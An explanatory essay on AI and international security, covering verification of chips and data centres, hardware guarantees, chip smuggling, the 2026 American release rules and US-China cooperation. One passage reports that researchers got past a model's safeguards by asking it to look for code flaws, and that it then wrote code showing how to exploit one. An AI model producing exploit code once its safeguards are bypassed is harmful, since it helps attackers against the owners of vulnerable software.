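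Some of their other proposals need less new technology. The United States could give Congress more control over first strikes, or have companies train their models to respect other countries' sovereignty. But developers can't yet make models refuse requests reliably, and anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can cheaply undo such training. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals, who might take them as a sign that the weapons were close.

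Patell and Guest think restraint becomes more practical if rivals are uncertain about the danger. Suppose a rival sees a 50 percent chance that AI can bring a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it, and a 50 percent chance that it would then threaten the rival's survival. The combined risk is 12.5 percent. If the rival rates the harm of losing its independence at 100 and the harm of a preventive war at 10, it prefers war. If imperfect promises reduce the third chance to 20 percent, the combined risk falls to 5 percent and the rival prefers to wait.

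This is a better argument for restraint than any single mechanism in the paper, because the promises only have to change a close decision. Restraint would also only need to last until the rival caught up or found another way to protect itself. The argument fails when a rival is already almost sure it will lose its independence.

The theory predicts that large, fast shifts in power will tempt states to attack preventively. The American decision not to attack China in 1964 fits this prediction, because that shift was slow and an attack would have been risky. No state is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's frontier AI project to prevent such a shift, so the prediction remains untested for AI.

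## AI chips and data centres: what rivals can observe

A government has to know what a rival is building before it can deter the rival's AI project or trust the rival's promises about it. How much it can find out differs greatly by stage, from chip manufacturing to the finished model.

### From the chip factory to the finished model

Very few companies can make frontier AI chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that a secret factory for frontier chips isn't feasible today because it would be too large and complex.

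Some parts are also easier to link to AI than others. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the fast memory and advanced packaging go almost entirely into AI chips. The silicon wafers for advanced processors also go into phones and computers, and the four leading American designers of AI chips used only about 11 percent of them in 2024 and 2025. An inspector who counted memory would therefore learn a lot about AI without learning much about the rest of the electronics industry.

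This concentration may weaken as China builds its own industry. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable fast memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia's lead in total computing power would shrink less, from roughly 200 times to 100 times, because Nvidia is getting more computing out of each gigabyte of memory.

Chip sales are harder to follow than chip production. Researchers work them out from company accounts, analysts' estimates and capital spending. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Even when researchers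 know who owns a chip, they don't necessarily know where it is.

The largest data centres are the most visible stage. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates from late November 2026. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI.

| Site | Main company | Power for computing (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
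| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that Microsoft's site in Wisconsin will reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. By comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

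Outsiders find AI data centres from news reports, building permits and satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Observers can then estimate the site's power from the number and size of the cooling fans. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit stated. In Wisconsin, however, the researchers at first mistook one type of cooling for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. About 80 percent of the power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

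Power is also only a rough guide to computing. New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, because the two sites use different chips.

The same methods work in China without Chinese permission, though less precisely. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, about 5 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. The previous estimate was 89,000 H100-equivalents and 184 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

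The database covers 99 sites and an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent. Much of the rest is probably in smaller sites, which look more like ordinary buildings. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital, and 100 of the chips fit in a 12-metre container. Intelligence agencies may do better than the software did in this single public test.

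Training runs are much harder to observe than the buildings that house them. A large site can run many jobs at once for different customers, and the contracts are often secret. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses its computing power unless companies that rent out chips have to identify their customers.

Outsiders can test a model if its developer releases it, but a model that a company keeps for its own use may leave no public trace. Even with full access, outsiders could not be sure what a model is for, since the same model can find software flaws for a bank or a spy agency.

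### Limiting size instead of purpose

AI models fall into Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone", but the hardware behind the largest ones looks more promising for arms control because it is big and few companies own it. However, a data centre training a model to plan air strikes looks the same as one training a chatbot.

States could therefore check a limit on the size of all training runs much more easily than a limit on military runs alone. Integration would still be a problem, because the same data centres serve businesses, hospitals and ministries, and inspectors might learn about all of them.

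How easily outsiders could check a size limit depends on where states set it. Proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. If chips achieve 40 percent of that in practice, the time needed to reach each limit is:

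| H100-equivalents | Can a satellite find the site? | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 5 months | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 15 days | 5 months | 40 years |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless someone hides it | 1.5 days | 15 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | Yes, and hiding it is difficult | 3.5 hours | 1.5 days | 5 months |

A cheater would need tens of thousands of chips to break the highest limit within a year or so, and a site holding that many is hard to hide. With a thousand chips, a cheater could break the middle limit in five months, and satellites would be little help in finding such a small site. The highest limit is the easiest to check but also allows the most powerful models.

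### Checking an agreement on training

Inspectors would have to track new chips, find hidden ones and monitor the chips they already know about. Researchers have proposed four main methods.

| Method | What it detects | What it could expose | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Missing or undeclared chips | How much computing power each owner has, and where | Could start now at the few factories; older chips need a census |
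| Inspecting sites | Undeclared chips, and chips running when they should be off | The site's layout, security and customers | Could start now if states allow access |
| Records of computing work | False reports about what chips did | Training methods, data and the model itself | Partly developed |
| Hardware guarantees | Forbidden training, skipped tests, chips in the wrong place | Little if the design is sound, possibly a lot if it has a hidden flaw | Basic location tools exist; the full system doesn't |

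Inspectors could start counting AI chips at the factory, recording each one and following it to a registered data centre. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose also registering factories and chip-making equipment, and checking all of these sites and equipment through random visits. They expect a census of existing chips to find most of them, because a few large companies own the vast majority. But governments could press companies to falsify their records, so a census could not rule out secret government data centres.

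Site inspections need the least new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), adds measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Network traffic is informative because chips training one large model have to exchange data constantly, whereas chips answering users' questions can work in small separate groups. If inspectors still can't tell what chips are doing, the treaty would require the owner to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

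Inspectors can use cameras and sensors to monitor a data centre around the clock, much as nuclear inspectors do, without recording the AI model inside. But they would still learn where the power lines, cooling and guards are, which would help a saboteur.

Records could show what the chips computed. During training, a developer could regularly save copies of the model and a log of the data used between them. Inspectors would then pick some of these stretches at random, repeat the computation and check that they got the same result. If a developer had falsified 5 percent of the stretches, repeating 60 of them would expose at least one false stretch with a probability of:

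1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent

Repeating the declared work catches lies about it but doesn't reveal work that the developer left out of the records, so the records have to account for nearly all the chips' time. Just 1 percent of Colossus 2's capacity is almost 15,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10²⁵ operations in ten days. Repeating the work also requires the data and the model, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so the two sides would need a machine that both trusted to do the check and report only the result.

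### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Aarne and Petrie want to build that trusted machine into the AI hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller chip, the guarantee processor, which would monitor it. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would disable itself. The processor could issue a signed statement that a training run stayed below a limit or that a model passed a safety test, without revealing the model.

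The same device can also verify its location. Suppose a trusted computer sends a signal and gets a signed answer after 4 milliseconds. Light travels about 1,200 kilometres in that time, so the chip can be at most 600 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the answer but not speed it up. The check fails only if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it on another machine.

The system could only report what chips do, or it could also enforce rules. If it only reports, a state that breaks the rules can stop providing reports, and others have to respond with sanctions or by dropping their own restraint. An enforcing device would refuse to run a forbidden computation, even after it was smuggled abroad. Its rules would change only if all or most of the member states signed an update, so no government could suddenly release its own chips from them. This is also dangerous, because a state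 that secretly found a way round the rules could refuse to sign the repair and leave everyone else bound.

States could also require chips to have operating licences that expire, and let each bloc refuse to renew the other's. Aarne and Petrie compare this to the threat of mutual sabotage, but say it carries less risk of explosions. Lagging states could use this veto to bargain for a slower pace or a share of the technology.

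Rivals would have good reason to suspect each other's hardware. People have long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. One solution is to use two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and have the device lock if their outputs differ. The extra parts might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 percent to 10 percent of the AI chip's cost.

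Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a manufacturer had slipped in n compromised devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 63 percent for 1,000 compromised devices and over 99.99 percent for 10,000, but only 0.1 percent for one. Sampling therefore protects well against a large secret training run, which would need many compromised devices, but hardly at all against theft, since a single device may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

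The researchers think a basic version could spread fairly quickly, but a version that rival states trust would take much longer. It would also have to deal with the millions of chips already in use, only some of which manufacturers could recall and refit. Until then, the guarantees would cover only some data centres.

### Weapons that only defend

If such hardware worked, states might use it to prove that a weapon was only for defence. Aarne and Petrie imagine a drone controlled by a language model that can tell attack from defence. Its owner would train the model to refuse to take part in attacks, and the guarantee processor would prove to rivals that the drone was running that model. This would be a more ambitious version of active shields and could move states towards Jervis's "doubly stable" world.

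Aarne and Petrie call this one of their most speculative ideas, and the difficulties are serious. Proving which model a drone runs doesn't prove how the model will behave in battle, and the owner might replace the chip once a war began. Attack and defence have also long been hard to distinguish, since a strike on a missile launcher inside enemy territory can be part of an attack or a defence against one. The drones in Ukraine run on small, cheap computers that a system for data-centre chips would not cover.

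### Smuggled chips

American limits on selling chips to China provide the clearest recent evidence of how well anyone tracks them. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had never acknowledged this before. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia had earlier said it had found no evidence of diversion.

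Huang also testified about Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, after inspecting its data centres and getting the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Huang nevertheless said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. When the owner controls what inspectors see, an inspection can raise suspicions without resolving them.

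Nvidia has introduced Fleet Intelligence, which helps to identify where its chips are. Location checks would not stop Chinese developers from renting chips abroad, because the chips would be where their owners had registered them. Only customer records would show who was using them. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports that Chinese developers already rent chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

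The hearing did not establish how many chips smugglers have moved. It is also an imperfect guide to how much smuggling would occur under a treaty, because China never agreed to the American limits and has no duty to enforce them. A government that had signed a treaty might help catch smugglers. But it might also report chips as stolen while using them in a secret project, and some ordinary smuggling would make the false report easier to believe.

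### Why checking may get harder

Better training methods steadily reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 100,000 H100s today and the requirement halves every year. After four years it would take 6,250, few enough to fit in a building that satellites would probably miss. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) likewise says that rivals can probably see each other's projects well while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but that this could change.

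Aarne and Petrie answer that better methods help the largest developers too, so inspectors only need to follow the frontier as it moves. The owners of the most powerful models could then use them to defend against weaker ones. This answer is reasonable if the fear is that one state will dominate the others, but it is less reassuring about biological weapons, where attackers may have the advantage and a model can be dangerous without being the best in the world.

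A cheater could also spread one training run over many sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would need only about 5 megawatts per site, and together they could perform 10²⁷ operations in five months if the connections between them caused no delay. Slow connections would probably lengthen the run. Spreading the work also creates more chances to get caught. If each site has a 10 percent chance of discovery, the chance that inspectors find at least one of the 20 is 88 percent. Scher and Thiergart expect cheating under a treaty to be covert and spread out in this way, even though developers now train models mostly at a few large sites.

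Copying is harder to counter than either of these, because a thief gets the result of a huge training run without needing the chips. Modifying a stolen model takes far less computing than training it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban modifications that use more than 10²³ operations, but 100 H100s in a container could perform that many in about two weeks, so guarding the model is more useful than looking for the container.

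### Which limits could states check?

States could already verify a limit on the number of AI chips made worldwide by placing inspectors at the few important factories. They could also verify limits on the size of the largest data centres and confirm that a particular site is switched off. These checks need no new hardware, but each requires a government's permission to enter sites or factories. Satellites could provide a useful check on very large sites even without that permission.

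Limits on what declared data centres do will take longer to make verifiable. Proving that a site did no training run above an agreed size, or that a developer ran certain safety tests, requires hardware that both sides trust and records that account for almost all of the chips' time. Developing these is mostly an engineering problem. A simpler system based on cameras, network measurements and switching off doubtful chips could be used in the meantime, but it would cost the owners much more.

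States may never be able to verify that nobody has a small hidden cluster or a copy of a dangerous model. They may also be unable to check a promise to use general AI only for peaceful purposes, because the purpose depends on what people do with the answers. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could rule out even 10,000 to 100,000 hidden H100s if a state tried hard to conceal them. An agreement could still work with gaps of this size if the hidden chips were too few for their owner to overtake everyone else, which is more likely when the declared data centres are very large.

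The theory predicts that states will agree to limit a capability more easily when rivals can see it, and less easily when its civilian and military uses look alike. Rivals can already see each other's largest data centres but have not agreed to limit training, so visibility alone has not been enough. Nobody has yet tested whether verification would make an agreement possible.

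## From properties to AI policy

Governments can respond to the properties of AI without waiting for a treaty, and each property suggests a different kind of measure. A country can decide by itself who gets a new model first, which chips its companies may export and which research it pays for.

| Property | Policy it points to | Example | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence-defence balance: attack is cheap | Early access for defenders | Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives its best hacking model to selected defenders | Record numbers of patches and no matching rise in attacks, for unclear reasons |
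| Destructiveness: harm could be extreme | Restricted release | Limited launches of new American models | Delays of a few weeks |
| First-mover advantage: being first pays | Shared benefits or assurances | Civilian nuclear help under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Most states gave up the bomb; nothing similar exists for AI |
| Power volatility: power could shift fast | Warnings and regular talks | A US-China channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September 2026 |
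| Observability: rivals can see large sites | Inspections | Satellite estimates of data centres | Works for very large sites, but no treaty uses it |
| Dual use: purposes are hard to tell apart | Control of scarce inputs | American limits on chip exports to China | China has far fewer chips, but smuggling and renting continue |
| Strategic gradient: advances keep paying | A joint slowdown | Progress data that AI companies publish | No joint slowdown so far |

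Chip controls work because only a few companies make the necessary hardware. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, which kept the ban on selling advanced chips to China and Russia. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule also placed the first restrictions on exporting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Models that anyone can download were exempt. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. The older limits have probably done more to reduce China's stock of chips than to hold back its best models, because Chinese developers can rent chips abroad and learn from published work.

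When a technology gives an advantage to whoever develops it first, the leader can try to make rivals less afraid of losing. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams that mind a rival's success less take fewer risks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a similar bargain by promising civilian nuclear technology to states that forgo nuclear weapons. OpenAI made a more limited promise in its 2018 charter, which said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if that rival came close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival qualified, and it was still competing in late 2026.

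Some of these measures conflict. Early access gives more people a dangerous capability, which is what restricted release tries to prevent. In June 2026 the American government pursued both.

### The American release rules of 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) must use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer together choose these partners, who use the model to protect critical infrastructure. The order also creates a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies find flaws, check them and distribute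 patches.

An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order's 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so they give most defenders no head start. The order doesn't say how long the partners then have the model to themselves, and the length of that head start can matter a great deal. If defenders with the new model fixed half of their remaining flaws every 30 days, they would fix 28 percent in 14 days, 50 percent in 30 days and 88 percent in 90 days.

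The order almost failed. Lawfare, a legal and security publication, reports that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Critics said the draft would slow American companies in the race with China, and some feared that voluntary review would become mandatory licensing. The signed version states that it creates no licensing requirement.

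Ten days later the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to selected defenders. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received an export control directive on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

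The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including weaker ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the withdrawal protected almost nobody, because a recall reduces danger only to the extent that the recalled model helps attackers more than the tools they already have. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, although it says the government's AI testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

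The withdrawal also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were supposed to benefit from early access. The government approved its return to a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Export controls were a poor fit for the problem because they are designed to keep technology from foreigners, and an American criminal could have used the same bypass. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the concern about foreign access.

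OpenAI reached a similar result by a different route when, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company did not want this kind of government vetting to become the norm. The administration had cleared a wide launch by 8 July, so the partners had a head start of about 12 days, which would be enough to fix about a quarter of the flaws in the example above.

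Critics on the left and right concluded that the voluntary system was in effect a licensing system. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that no company can freely refuse a request after seeing what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which generally favours faster innovation, also describes the order as creating involuntary advance approval. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

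The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that remained open, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. The secrecy also favours large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview.

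The best argument for the government's action against Anthropic is the need for speed. If a model could help cripple a power grid, officials would need to stop it within hours. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Such a law could allow an immediate pause and require the government to show soon afterwards that the model adds a danger other models don't. It could also cover biological risks, which the order's test leaves out.

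### How long defenders have

Early access helps only if leading companies discover a dangerous capability before attackers have it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this is likely even though training gets cheaper all the time. They write a model's performance, p, as:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on computing power for training. The function f_h turns money into computing operations, and f_a turns operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better training methods improve f_a. Either improvement has an access effect, in which a given level of performance gets cheaper and more people can afford it. It also has a performance effect, in which a given budget buys more performance and the biggest spenders reach capabilities that nobody has had before.

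The cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, halving about every six months. Suppose the same rate applied to a frontier model that costs $1 billion. A group with $100 million could match it after 20 months, and one with $10 million after 40. But after 20 months, the leader could spend $1 billion on a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. If the group with $100 million also doubled its budget every year, it would match the original model after 13 months.

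In practice the gap is shorter, since downloadable models trail the best ones by only four to six months. One reason is that a developer can publish its model's weights, which lets others use the model without paying to train one. Pilz and colleagues point out that nobody can reverse such a release. They assume that computing power largely determines performance, so they leave out the skill of researchers and the theft of models.

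The time before a capability spreads is useful only if the leading developer notices the capability, tells defenders and has a defence to offer. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to make the largest developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and share what they find. They think overseeing these few companies can deal with the most severe risks, "at least for a time".

Having the better model may not be enough to protect against attacks in fields such as biology, where a weaker model might already help an attacker. Pilz and colleagues advise governments to watch for capabilities that pose this risk and prepare ways to restrict their spread.

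### Choosing what to build first

Policymakers can also try to change the properties of technology instead of just responding to them. One version of this, which Bostrom calls differential technological development, is to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related idea in 2023 called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He put more weight on building defences quickly and was wary of giving any central authority the power to decide what others may build.

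The argument depends on the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose a new means of attack will arrive in two years and the defence against it in three, leaving people exposed for a year. Bringing the defence forward by a year or delaying the attack by a year would close the gap, but speeding up both by a year would leave it unchanged. Speeding up AI progress in general is therefore not defensive acceleration, even if it produces better defences.

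The American order includes some of this in modest form. Besides the clearinghouse, it directs officials to look for existing grant money that could fund AI tools for finding flaws.

Decisions about publishing research also affect who gets a capability first. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. It helps attackers little if they would have made the discovery anyway or lack the skill to use it. It helps defenders a lot if a fix exists and they can spread it quickly. Disclosing a software flaw often favours defence for this reason, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against assuming the same of their field. For instance, a new method for making fake videos exploits people's trust in what they see, which a software update can't fix.

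OpenAI tested a cautious approach in 2019 by releasing its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months. At the end, it reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean the caution prevented misuse or the model was never very dangerous.

Secrecy can also serve safety by keeping competitors from catching up. Dafoe suggested in 2018 that if catastrophe is more likely when competitors are close together, those in the lead should stop their capabilities from spreading. At the time, researchers published most basic AI work openly. He expected this to change if people came to see AI as a strategic asset, and it largely has. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find a company's mistakes, and rivals may assume the worst about its capabilities. In the United States, a government ban on publication would also face strict constitutional limits on stopping speech in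 advance.

### When defence looks like attack

Defensive tools can make rivals less safe, as missile defences did during the Cold War. A state with very secure networks could hack others with less fear of retaliation. The American order adds to this worry by giving a central role to the NSA, which protects government networks and also breaks into foreign ones. A model that finds flaws in American software also finds them in the same software abroad, so Chinese officials can't easily tell whether early access is for defenders or spies.

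When the government learns of a flaw in Linux, publishing a patch protects Chinese servers as well as American ones, so it makes both countries safer. If an agency instead keeps the flaw secret for its own use, servers in both countries stay vulnerable. The order calls for distributing patches but does not require agencies to disclose every flaw they find.

Research that helps both attackers and defenders is also hard to filter. The technique that led to Fable 5's withdrawal involved asking it to look for flaws in code, which defenders do every day. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter stops 99 percent of these and 2 percent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would stop 99 malicious ones and about 20,000 harmless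 ones. Funders of differential development face the same difficulty when they decide whether a project is mainly defensive.

Politics may also matter more than any property of the technology. Phone calls nearly stopped the executive order. When the government withdrew Anthropic's models, it was already in court with Anthropic over the Defense Department's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". The government gave Anthropic an order, but two weeks later it sent OpenAI a request. The difference may reflect the dispute with Anthropic, or OpenAI may have seen what happened to Anthropic and cooperated earlier. Still, these models first came to the government's attention because of their hacking ability.

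### Six conditions for cooperation

Dafoe's 2018 research agenda combined political and technical factors in six conjectures about when states will cooperate on transformative AI. He thought AI looked worse than other fields on four of them and possibly better on the other two.

| Cooperation is more likely when | AI's prospects in 2018, according to Dafoe | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides see a strong interest in a deal | Good, if they came to fear an unrestricted race | Mixed: both governments discuss the risks, but Trump plays them down |
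| They trust each other | Fairly good: China and the West cooperated more than most rivals in past arms races | Worse after years of chip controls, though the leaders now meet often |
| They agree on what compliance would mean | Poor | Still poor, except on a few general principles |
| Compliance is easy to verify quickly and publicly | Poor, but technology might help | Better for very large data centres, still poor for small ones and for finished models |
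| Being cheated costs little | Poor, but technology might help | Probably worse, because a cheater can gain more in a few months of fast progress |
| Other incentives to cheat are low | Poor | Still poor while each advance keeps paying |

The risk of being cheated is the hardest to assess. Dafoe expected it to be low if a cheater would need a long time to break out, if defence had the advantage, or if the next capabilities were predictably minor. Faster progress makes all three conditions less likely. But leads in AI have been short so far, so a state that discovered cheating might catch up before suffering much harm.

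The conjectures are hard to test because Dafoe doesn't say how much each condition matters or how many have to hold. They are more useful for predicting what kind of agreement comes first. If verification is weak and states can gain by cheating, they should start with promises that require little sacrifice and do little damage if the other side breaks them.

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to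 speed up work on military crisis communications.

Such a channel needs little trust, because each side reveals only what it chooses to report. It could still prevent a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

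US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a hotline because it concerns how each side fights. But neither side can check whether the other complies, and "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to switching a system on.

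Dafoe noted that cooperation often begins with norms like this one, moves on to limited treaties and ends with institutions. He described four possible institutions for AI, each stronger than the last: one that sets safety standards, one that rules on violations so that states can impose sanctions, one that enforces the rules itself, and one that controls the dangerous technology outright, as the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 would have done. He considered a standards agency feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing, because states need a shared definition of compliance before anyone can check it.

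The talks have made a small start on standards. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The two countries could go further by agreeing on which test results would require an alert. But when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.
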